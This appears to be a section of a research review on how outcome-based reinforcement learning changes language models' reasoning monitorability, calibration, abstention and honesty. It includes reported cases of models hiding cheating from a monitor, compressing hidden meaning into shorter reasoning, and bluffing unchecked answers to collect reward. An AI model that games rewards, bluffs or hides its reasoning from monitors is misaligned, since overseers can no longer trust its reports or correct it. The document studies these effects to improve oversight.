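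### Reasoning left over from earlier training

Models may also keep writing text that has stopped being useful. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 essay, compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain after they lose their function. Training reinforces whatever appeared in high-scoring attempts, including text that did not help produce the answer. Unless the reward penalises length, useless text does little to lower it.

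The author offers this as an explanation for the plateau in Anthropic's hint tests. At first, attempts that state the deciding fact are right more often, so training reinforces them. Meanwhile, the model learns to use the fact without stating it. Once attempts that leave the fact unstated are right just as often, training stops favoring those that state it, and the share of each stays roughly the same.

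A toy calculation shows how this race could set the height of the plateau. Let e be the share of attempts that state the fact, and d the difference in accuracy between those attempts and the silent ones. Under the growth rule from the toy case with a ceiling, e rises at the rate

e(1 − e)d

The log-odds of openness, ln(e/(1 − e)), then rise at the rate d. If d starts at d₀ and decays exponentially with time constant τ, the log-odds level off after rising by a total of d₀τ.

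If 20% of attempts are open at the start and d₀τ is 1.5, openness levels off at about 53%. It levels off at 83% if the silent skill takes twice as long to learn, and at 35% if it takes half as long. About 63% of the rise in log-odds comes in the first period of length τ, so most of the gain is early. Nobody has measured d over a training run, but researchers could measure it by having checkpoints answer with and without stating the fact. On this account, openness should stop rising when the gap closes, even if accuracy is still improving on other problems.

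As evidence that models can stop needing their reasoning, the essay reports a further test of the loan model by Arditi. Forced to answer without any reasoning, the model followed the nationality rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% with a prompt that did not ask for reasoning. The author concludes that the reasoning was mostly vestigial and attributes the drop from 99.5% to the unfamiliar format. That conclusion seems too strong, because guessing would be right about half the time, so the model kept only about 48% to 63% of its advantage over chance. The model could often reach the answer without writing out its reasoning, but the reasoning may still have accounted for much of that advantage.

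One reader replied that vestigial reasoning would mostly disappear if a model were trained purely on outcomes with a strong length penalty and tested on familiar inputs. The author agreed that the penalty would probably remove it, but worried that it would also encourage models to pack hidden meaning into fewer words. Another reader pointed out that a model can't produce a long mathematical proof in a single silent step. The author replied that a model might still do five steps at a time silently and write out all of them. The text would then be partly necessary, and a monitor could still learn something from it.

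A commenter on the loan study argued that the model's dependence on its text was temporary. Reading nationality straight from the prompt is more reliable than reading it from a rationalisation, the commenter reasoned, so with longer or noisier training the model should learn to ignore the text. Arditi and colleagues replied that the model could already have learned to do this but hadn't, perhaps because attention makes it easier to follow several hundred words of argument than to pick out one word in the prompt. The image-quality results show that training can weaken the dependence, though in a very different model and task.

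Evidence from fully trained reasoning models supports a limited version of the vestigial view. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step well before their reasoning ends, and that later steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little effect on performance. But the text before that point often matters. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rises as a model receives more of a reasoning trace, mainly because of the relevant content rather than the extra length.

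Meaningless text can also help a model. According to *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of mathematics problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51% when filler such as a string of numbers came before the answer. The extra tokens presumably let it do more computation. Outcome reward could therefore favour longer outputs even if the added text gives a monitor no useful information.

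### Two opposite findings about length

Monitorability fell when Xiong and colleagues allowed longer responses during training, although Guan and colleagues found that models were generally more monitorable when they reasoned for longer. Guan and colleagues' finding suggests that monitorability might rise during outcome-based training, since reasoning often gets longer, as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller of their two models on mathematics for 400 steps with three response-length limits, and the table gives the resulting g-mean² scores.

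| Limit in training | Mathematics tests | Programming tests | Science tests | General tests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Xiong and colleagues say that the OpenAI study varied how long a finished model reasoned when answering questions, while their own study varied the length limit during training and so produced different models. Suppose the model trained with a tight limit scores 0.32 for monitorability when it reasons briefly and 0.40 when it reasons at length, while the model trained with a loose limit scores 0.25 and 0.33. Longer reasoning then makes both models more monitorable, but the model trained with the loose limit is less monitorable at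 either length.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that a looser limit lets models learn diffuse, repetitive reasoning that is harder to monitor. A tight limit discourages such padding because unfinished responses get no correctness reward. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) gives this explanation some support, reporting that models write more and more unnecessary reasoning on trivial questions during RLVR.

The tests may have contributed to the fall by cutting every response off at 8,192 tokens. A model that learned to write responses that long may have hit the limit more often. An unfinished response can't match the hinted answer, so it counts as uninfluenced. If its reasoning discusses the hint at length, the monitor may still flag it, which lowers the score. The experiment also used only one model and one kind of training data, and much of the decline came from the programming tests.

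Too much pressure towards brevity can also make reasoning less complete and readable. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to give correct answers with shorter reasoning. A judge model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.62 after 100 steps and to 3.48 after 200. For monitorability, the best limit on reasoning length during training may therefore remove padding but leave room for the steps a reader needs.

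Longer reasoning alone does little to help a monitor catch cheating. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues started with a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it, so that a monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. Rewarding the model for each additional token of reasoning raised this share to 3.9%. Rewarding reasoning that carried more information about the output raised it to 37.4%, with responses of almost the same length.

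## Calibration and abstention when only correct answers are paid

Outcome-based training can make open reasoning more common because mentioning an influence usually doesn't reduce a model's reward. Abstaining, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing, does reduce the expected reward because a guess might be right by luck. This helps explain why abstention tends to decline under such training while monitorability often rises and levels off. The evidence that models abstain less is fairly clear, but the evidence on calibration is less clear because some common measures improve even while a model becomes more overconfident.

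### Why guessing beats abstaining

If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right gets 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" always gets 0. Guessing is therefore better than abstaining whenever it has any chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that rewarding only correctness encourages overconfident guessing because it treats abstentions and wrong answers the same.

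Under GRPO, an abstention on an answerable question can never have a positive advantage, because it gets zero reward and the group average is never below zero. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question, abstaining on four and guessing on four, and each guess has a 5% chance of being right. About 81% of the time, every guess is wrong, all eight advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. The rest of the time, at least one guess is right and gets a positive advantage, while the abstentions and any wrong guesses all get the same negative advantage. On average, training therefore makes the model guess more and abstain less.

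The pressure to answer instead of abstaining is weak on hard questions. Under the growth rule from the toy case with a ceiling, the log-odds of abstaining fall at a rate equal to the chance that a guess succeeds. Suppose a model abstains half the time on each of two questions, and its guesses succeed 50% of the time on the first and 5% of the time on the second. If those chances stay fixed, by the time abstention on the first question has fallen to 5%, abstention on the second has fallen only to about 43%. On a question with no answer, the direct pressure is zero, so a model that stops abstaining on such questions must have generalized the habit of answering from questions it could sometimes get right.

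In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about benchmarks, comparing language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns no more than a wrong answer. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and most leading benchmarks use this kind of scoring. Developers who select models by benchmark results would therefore favour guessing even if their training reward did not. A penalty for wrong answers would lower the expected score from guessing. A version of the argument appeared in Nature as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

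Kalai and colleagues also show why abstention is useful. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training would have to teach the model to abstain on those questions, but rewarding only correct answers encourages it to guess.

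Rewarding only correct answers should also make informative doubt rarer, because doubt is informative only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The more closely a model's doubts match its errors, the more training should suppress them. This applies only to doubt that varies between attempts at the same prompt, because GRPO compares attempts within a group. If a model hedges equally in all its attempts at a hard question, the hedging does not covary with the reward.

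### The loss of refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on questions that have no answer. They trained three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. On answerable problems, both a wrong answer and a refusal earned 0.

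They then tested the models on unanswerable word problems, on factual questions such as where all aliens are located, and on competition problems with essential information removed. One of these was to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, with no information about where the list starts. A trained model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

Refusal rates fell for all four models on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and test ended with a refusal rate above 10%. The models had not refused much to begin with, averaging at most about 20% across the three tests, and training removed most of those refusals.

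A refusal counted only if the final answer was exactly "I don't know", so a model that explained why the problem made no sense would have counted as answering. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a change in format. Inability to refuse is a less likely explanation for most of the models. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, three of the four models refused at least 70% of the time on every test.

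Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, found a similar decline with a broader measure. Their benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, including some with false premises, missing details or no known answer. A judge model counted any expression of uncertainty as an abstention, so changes in wording affect the results less. They tested checkpoints from successive stages of Tülu 3 training. In both the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions, abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, then declined after RLVR.

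Tülu 3's RLVR stage used mathematics problems and instructions that a program could check, whereas the benchmark covers many other subjects. The habit of answering evidently carried over to those other subjects, as the calculation for unanswerable questions suggested it would. On questions with missing context, however, abstention had already dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning.

The paper's most prominent result, an average drop of 24% in abstention, comes from two models that learned to reason from written examples, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1.1, so it is not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Their reasoning often expressed uncertainty that did not appear in the final answer, so a chain of thought can evidently be useful for monitoring even when the final answer is not honest about uncertainty. Giving s1.1 more tokens for reasoning made it more accurate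 but did not make it abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less.

### Confidence under GRPO

A model can also become overconfident without changing how often it abstains. The confidence curves mentioned earlier come from a run in which Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics for about 120 steps. They calculated confidence from the model's token probabilities. As average confidence rose above 0.98, its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model became almost equally confident in all its answers. The overconfidence error, which counts only groups of answers where confidence exceeds accuracy, also rose.

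The fuller results are more mixed. The table below shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks for confidence computed from token probabilities and for confidence that the model states as a number after its answer. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

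| Confidence measure | Accuracy | ECE | Overconfidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

ECE improved for both token probabilities and stated confidence. The overconfidence error rose for token probabilities and fell for stated confidence. Only AUROC worsened for both, ending close to chance for stated confidence. On three programming benchmarks, however, AUROC for token probabilities improved, from 0.659 to 0.788 on one of them. A general claim that GRPO ruins calibration is therefore too strong, even for this study.

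Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Ma and colleagues' formula makes the overconfidence error part of the ECE, so the error can't be 0.362 when the ECE is 0.248. That value is possible if they averaged over only the overconfident groups, but then the rise from 0.312 to 0.362 shows that the remaining overconfident answers got worse, not that overconfidence grew overall. They also attribute this rise to the 2024 AIME, but the numbers match the average over all five benchmarks. On the 2024 AIME itself, the error rose from 0.431 to 0.505.

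The average confidence of 0.98 is also puzzling, because average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. With the reported accuracy of 42.5% on the 2024 AIME, the ECE would have to be at least 0.55, but the reported value is 0.37. The curve and the table must therefore use different confidence scores or different responses. The curve's upward direction is believable, since it matches the fall in entropy in many other GRPO runs, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

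Token probabilities are an indirect measure of confidence because they reflect how likely the text is, not how likely the answer is to be correct (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*). Fan and colleagues also found that, even before reinforcement learning, the confidence numbers models state cluster on the same few values whether the answer is right or wrong.

### The proof of a gradient conflict

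Ma and colleagues also give a proof that accuracy and calibration conflict. For a single prompt, let A be the model's accuracy and C its average confidence. Each possible answer y has a confidence φ(y) and a reward R(y), which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The calibration loss ℓ(C, A) depends on the gap between C and A, and it increases with C when the model is overconfident (C > A).

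To raise accuracy, training should reinforce answers with above-average R. To raise confidence, it should reinforce answers with above-average φ. Using a standard measure of overlap between two directions of training (the Fisher metric), the overlap between these two is the covariance Cov(R, φ). An overconfident model needs lower confidence, so the direction that improves calibration is the second one reversed, and its overlap with the direction that improves accuracy is

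−(∂ℓ/∂C) × Cov(R, φ)

This is negative whenever right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. In that case, rewarding right answers also rewards confident ones, which raises the model's already excessive confidence.

The proof leaves out part of the effect, though. The loss also depends on A, and higher accuracy narrows the gap from the other side. Let c1 be the average confidence of right answers and c0 that of wrong ones. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then

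C − A = c0 − A(1 − c1 + c0)

Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the bracket can't be negative, and raising A can't widen the gap if c1 and c0 stay the same. For example, if confidence is 0.9 on right answers and 0.8 on wrong ones, and accuracy is 40%, average confidence is 0.84 and the gap is 0.44. When accuracy rises to 60%, average confidence rises to 0.86, consistent with the proof, but the gap shrinks to 0.26.

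Selecting right answers on a single prompt therefore can't explain growing overconfidence by itself. The model must also become more confident about the same answers, which is transmission in the Price equation. The proof leaves this out because it treats φ as fixed for each answer. It could happen because token probabilities rise whenever training concentrates on fewer answers, and the change can carry over to prompts on which the model is still usually wrong. If accuracy on a hard prompt stays at 20% while confidence rises from 0.84 to 0.98, the gap between them grows from 0.64 to 0.78.

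The conflict matters more for methods that add a reward for calibration, because such a reward can lower confidence and weaken the reinforcement of right answers. Maximising accuracy does not force a model to put all its probability on one correct answer, although Ma and colleagues claim it does. A model that splits its probability evenly between two correct answers also earns the full reward, as they in effect concede in their appendix. If the model does collapse onto one answer, the work on entropy suggests that the cause is how training reaches the maximum.

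### How higher accuracy can lower ECE

A model that is always fully confident has an ECE of 1 − A, where A is its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 40% to 63%, its ECE falls from 0.60 to 0.37, even though its confidence still carries no information.

Damani and colleagues observed something very close to this when they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They had removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. This made the questions a good test of calibration, because a model whose confidence tracked the available evidence would have reported very different confidence across the three groups.

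Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, and ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The final ECE equals one minus the accuracy, and AUROC was 0.50, so the model was probably stating nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer. On six datasets from outside the training distribution, accuracy hardly changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%. Because confidence grew without a matching gain in accuracy, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, again one minus the accuracy. The same training therefore appears to improve calibration on one set of questions and worsen it on another.

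AUROC avoids this problem because stating 100% confidence for everything gives 0.5 at any accuracy. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, tracked a version of it during training. For each question, they compared the model's confidence in its right and wrong answers, measured by average log-probability per token, and then averaged over questions. Under GRPO, accuracy kept improving while this score steadily declined. The score declined similarly under GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole responses instead of single tokens.

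They also proved that GRPO's basic update is equivalent to widening the total confidence gap between right and wrong answers, which doesn't guarantee a better ranking. Suppose three pairs of right and wrong answers have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, so the right answer ranks higher in two of them. If the gaps become 0.5, −0.05 and −0.05, their total rises from 0.1 to 0.4, but the right answer ranks higher in only one pair.

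The theorem shows only that the ranking need not improve, so it does not explain the steady decline. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that GRPO overfits easy examples and raises the probability of right and wrong answers together. Consistent with this, Jin and colleagues found that the gap in average probability between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's right and wrong answers narrowed after GRPO. It narrowed further when the model learned only from tokens with advantages of zero or more. In their earlier experiment with a Qwen model, the same restriction had produced the lowest entropy of any run, so low entropy and poor ranking do seem to occur together.

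Part of the decline might also come from a change in which questions are scored. The score can be computed only for questions with both right and wrong attempts, so easier questions drop out as the model learns to answer them correctly every time. If confidence is less informative on the harder questions that remain, the average could fall even if confidence ranked the attempts on each question as well as before.

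### Which stage of training does the damage

Other training stages also affect calibration, and in some models outcome-based training may not be the most harmful stage. Tu and colleagues compared how models from different training stages answered factual questions. In the table, accuracy and ECE cover only the questions that both compared models answered, and ECE uses the models' stated confidence. The numbers of unanswered questions are comparable only within a model family, because the question sets differed between families.

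| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions | ECE on shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| 14B after supervised training on reasoning | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| 14B after reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| 32B after supervised training on reasoning | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
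| 32B after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both Qwen families, nearly all the loss of abstention happened during supervised training on reasoning examples. ECE also rose at that stage, and reinforcement learning then slightly reduced it. At 32 billion parameters, the reduction reversed about four-fifths of the increase. Higher accuracy can't explain that reduction, because accuracy on the shared questions fell slightly.

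Reinforcement learning may still be partly responsible. The supervised examples came from DeepSeek-R1, whose training relied heavily on outcome rewards, so the Qwen models may have learned to answer everything by imitating a model that had learned to do so from reinforcement learning. To separate the effects of supervised training and reinforcement learning, researchers would need reasoning examples from a model trained without any reinforcement learning.

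The comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and R1 contradicts the usual account more strongly. R1's ECE was 0.179 lower, while its accuracy on the shared questions was only 7.1 percentage points higher. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, as their high ECE suggests, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. It would then have fallen from about 77% to 66%, so R1 seems to have become less overconfident on these questions. It is not clear which part of R1's training caused this, because the training was not purely outcome-based.

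The shared questions exclude those where the guessing incentive should matter most. R1 answered at least 399 questions that V3 had left unanswered, and Tu and colleagues describe its accuracy on such questions as modest. If its confidence on them was still around 66%, its calibration over everything it answered would be worse than 0.317 suggests. A model can therefore look better calibrated on the questions it always answered while also answering many new ones that it should have declined.

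*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that GRPO raised accuracy more than supervised fine-tuning did, but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning made them much better calibrated, even on unfamiliar data. The two methods rank differently in Tu and colleagues' results, probably because the supervised examples teach different things. Long worked solutions that always end in an answer teach a model to finish with an answer. Examples that mainly teach which decision is right could instead push its probabilities towards how often each decision is right.

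The same paper explains why GRPO could not help. The researchers sampled many responses from the starting models and looked at the probability of the final decision in each. It was high in nearly all of them, so there were no well-calibrated responses for training to reinforce. Even if there had been, GRPO would have reinforced them only if they were correct more often than the others.

### Whether calibration ever improves first

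Monitorability improves early in training and then plateaus. Few if any published curves show a similar early gain in calibration under purely outcome-based training. In the step-by-step curves from Ma and colleagues and from Wang, Lou and colleagues, calibration worsened from the start. Most other studies compare only the starting and final models, so they would not show a brief improvement.

An early fall in ECE would also be weak evidence of a side benefit by itself. Accuracy usually rises fastest at the start of training, so an overconfident model's ECE may well drop quickly and then level off. This would look like a side benefit reaching its plateau, but the model's confidence could be getting less informative throughout. Convincing evidence would also include a rise in AUROC, or a fall in average confidence towards accuracy on questions where accuracy had barely changed.

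Calibration can improve early in ordinary supervised training. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, trained two image classifiers and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on multiple-choice science questions. In all three cases, ECE reached its minimum early and then rose while accuracy improved only marginally. For one image classifier, the minimum came around epoch 60 of 200. After that, its low-confidence predictions gradually became almost as confident as its predictions on easy images. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) also reports an early minimum in ECE for a supervised image classifier.

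These curves resemble the plateau but aren't evidence about reinforcement learning, and the mechanism is probably different. Ordinary supervised training keeps pushing the probability of the correct label towards 1 even after the model picks that label, so confidence can keep growing when there is almost no accuracy left to gain. GRPO stops reinforcing answers to a prompt once all the attempts are right. Its overconfidence would have to come from prompts that still produce mixed results, or from behaviour learned on some prompts that carries over to others.

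*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* includes a reinforcement learning method whose calibration improved for a long stretch of training. The classifier was very underconfident at first, with an ECE above 0.6, because accuracy rose faster than confidence, and calibration improved as confidence caught up. Calibration can improve this way only if a model's confidence is below its accuracy. The language models in these studies mostly started out overconfident, so any further rise in confidence widened the gap unless accuracy rose faster.

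## When a reward makes a model honest and when it makes it bluff

Rewarding a claim that no program has checked can create an incentive similar to the incentive to guess. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out when such a reward makes a model more honest and when it makes the model bluff. Honesty can rise steadily, dip and recover, or collapse during training, and they could predict much of this from measurements taken beforehand. Honesty isn't purely a side benefit in their experiments, because they sometimes rewarded it directly.

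### An answer that pays without a check

In one task, a model sees a Python function with its specification and must say whether the function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. A program can check the counterexample by comparing the function's output with that of a reference solution. Tests can't confirm the answer "correct", because a function that passes them may still fail on other inputs. The reward is therefore b whenever the model answers "correct", r for "buggy" with a valid counterexample, and zero for "buggy" with an invalid one.

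On a buggy program, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the counterexample works. If that happens with probability p, an attempt earns pr on average. Suppose a GRPO group contains n answers to a buggy program, of which k are bluffs and the rest are attempts. The expected average reward is

(k × b + (n − k) × pr) / n

Subtracting this from what each kind of answer earns gives the expected advantages:

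bluff: ((n − k)/n) × (b − pr)

attempt: (k/n) × (pr − b)

Training favours attempts if pr is larger than b and bluffs if pr is smaller, whatever the mix of answers. The basic condition for honesty is therefore pr/b > 1.

If b = 0.6, r = 0.7 and p = 0.77, a bluff earns 0.6 on average and an attempt earns 0.539, so pr/b is about 0.90. In a group of eight with two bluffs, each bluff then has an expected advantage of about 0.046 and each attempt about −0.015. Raising r to 0.9 increases pr/b to about 1.16, which makes the expected advantage negative for bluffs and positive for attempts.

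Most of the experiments used logic puzzles written in Datalog, a simple language of facts and rules. The model had to say whether a statement follows from the facts. To answer "underivable", it had to list everything that does follow, and a program checked the list. The model received a reward of b for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. A program could have checked the proofs too, but Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately omitted this check to imitate the code task. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs the model called buggy, or the share of underivable statements it called underivable.

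### Two quantities that change during training

The basic condition leaves out the programs that really are correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and reinforcing it also makes the model more likely to give that answer on buggy programs. The fuller condition for a training step to raise honesty is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate of the counterexamples, weighted towards buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The other term, κ, is the pull from the correct programs. On the code task,

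κ = s × (W_o / W_t)

W_o and W_t measure how uncertain the model's verdicts still are on correct and buggy programs, respectively. If h is the probability that the model labels a program buggy, that program contributes h(1 − h), which is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and zero when h is 0 or 1. The factor s measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdicts on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs.

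For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, W_o/W_t was 1.04 and s was 0.89 before reinforcement learning, so κ was about 0.92. The weighted success rate was 0.67, below the plain rate of 0.735. Honesty would therefore rise from the first step only if pr/b, in terms of the plain rate, exceeded about 2.1.

The pull fades as the model becomes more confident about the correct programs, and the success rate rises if training rewards only valid counterexamples. Above 2.1, honesty should rise steadily. Between 1 and 2.1, it should fall at first and recover once the pull fades, as long as the model still makes some attempts. Below 1, it should collapse unless the success rate improves quickly enough.

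The table shows four runs with this model. Before reinforcement learning, it called 66% of buggy programs buggy and 80% of correct programs correct.

| pr/b | Buggy called buggy, step 10 | Buggy called buggy, step 40 | Buggy called buggy, step 100 | Correct called correct, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 0% | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 82% | 74% | 79% |
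| 3.00 | 87% | 99% | 93% | 45% |

The runs at 1.25 and 0.95 had the same honesty score at step 40, but only the run at 1.25 later recovered. A developer who stopped both runs at that step could not have used this score to tell them apart.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation for the dip by removing the correct programs from training, which sets κ to zero. At the same ratio of 1.25, the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy at step 10, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. With no correct programs in training to discourage this answer, by step 30 it called every correct program buggy. This was a single run, but the theory had predicted both results.

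The dip was much smaller on the easier logic puzzles. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. The timing fitted the theory only roughly, since the calculated turning point was 4 to 8 steps too early even after allowing for momentum in the Adam optimiser.

The code run at 2.00 looks more like a plateau, since its honesty score stayed near 80% from step 40 to step 80. Two opposing pressures may have balanced. As a model calls more programs buggy, it becomes surer about the buggy ones and less sure about the correct ones, so the pressure from the correct programs grows relative to the pressure from the buggy ones. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, honesty levelled off while the training signal was still strong.

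### Paying too much for the honest verdict

The model trained with pr/b at 3.00 caught nearly all the bugs but also called more than half of the correct programs buggy. Updates on buggy programs make a model more likely to answer "buggy" for every program, while updates on correct programs offset this. From measurements before training, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that the updates on correct programs would be too weak to do so once pr/b passed a ceiling of about 2.15 to 2.2.

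The results for a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, agree with this. It called 74% of correct programs correct before training, 78% after training at a ratio of 2, and only 52% after training at a ratio of 3. In these experiments the harm starts somewhere between 2 and 3, but one run per model at each ratio isn't enough to confirm the exact ceiling.

The honesty score doesn't reflect this harm because it covers only buggy programs. The test set has equal numbers of buggy and correct programs, so overall accuracy is the average of the accuracy on each. For Qwen2.5-Coder, overall accuracy was 73% before training, about 77% after training at a ratio of 2, and 69% after training at a ratio of 3. The run at 3 had the highest honesty score but judged programs less accurately than the starting model. On code, the ceiling is also only just above the 2.1 needed for a steady rise, so almost no payoff produces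 a steady rise without this harm.

### The race below the threshold

When pr/b is below 1, bluffs gradually replace attempts. But while the model still makes attempts, a checker rewards only the valid ones, so the success rate rises. In what Bottman and Oblomkov call a race, honesty recovers if the success rate rises far enough before the attempts run out.

To test this, they compared the checker's reward with one given at random for honest verdicts. The probability of the random reward equalled the starting model's success rate, so both rewards had the same expected value at first. Only the checker's expected reward rose as the model improved.

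On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker, to as low as 6% in one, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which took the ratio past 1. By the end, attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about one of those points came from attempting easier puzzles.

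Runs could recover through this race only if they started close to the threshold. At 0.93, one of two runs with the checker recovered within 100 steps, and at 0.80 none did. Still, this is the best-controlled result in the paper, because the two rewards differed only in whether validity mattered. It also shows that the expected reward at the start of training does not determine where a run ends.

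The researchers also simulated the race and recorded the simulation's predictions for harder puzzles at 0.92 before running the experiment. It predicted that each run with the checker had a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the checker reached 60%, and all three lottery runs collapsed. A simple rule that everything below 1 fails would have predicted those outcomes equally well. But the simulation also correctly predicted that the runs with the checker would stay more honest than the lottery runs. The runs with the checker ended 20% to 47% honest, compared with at most 0.2% for the lottery runs.

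### Seven tests of the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the basic condition in seven settings. In two of them, the model first had extra practice that rewarded only valid proofs and lists. The table shows the ratios, closest to the threshold, at which every run with the checker collapsed (at most 20% honest) or survived (at least 60% honest).

| Setting | Starting p | All collapsed at pr/b | All survived at pr/b |
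|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after practice | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Abstention on school mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. This is good support for the condition, but it is less precise than it sounds, because three code runs above 1 ended between 20% and 60%, which counts as neither outcome, and many of the ratios in the table are based on a single run.

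The most informative comparison kept the payoffs fixed, with r/b at 1.39, and changed the model through practice. On the harder puzzles, the model started with a success rate p of 0.66, so pr/b was 0.92, and none of three runs survived. After practice raised p to 0.77 and pr/b to 1.07, all three runs survived. Practice had also reduced the pull from the derivable puzzles, so the higher success rate may not fully explain the difference.

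The threshold of 1 may not carry over to standard GRPO, because these runs did not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. For the easier puzzles, the researchers calculate that this division would lower the threshold to about pr/b = 0.77, the point where r equals b. When r is only slightly larger than b, the rewards in a group of bluffs and valid attempts, with no failed attempts, are nearly equal. Dividing by that small spread greatly increases the push towards honest attempts. The researchers didn't test this in training.

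### A penalty for wrong answers

The same reasoning applies to abstention. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. A model that is right with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average by answering, which beats abstaining only if

λ < p/(1 − p)

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 70.1% of the time when it answered grade-school mathematics problems, so the break-even penalty λ is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. A larger penalty should push the model into always abstaining. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and gives the earlier condition, with b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The safe answer here is "I don't know", so a model that collapses gives that answer even to problems it can solve.

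Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model with four penalties. With penalties of about 0.6 and 1.9, it abstained on at most 3% of test problems. With a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

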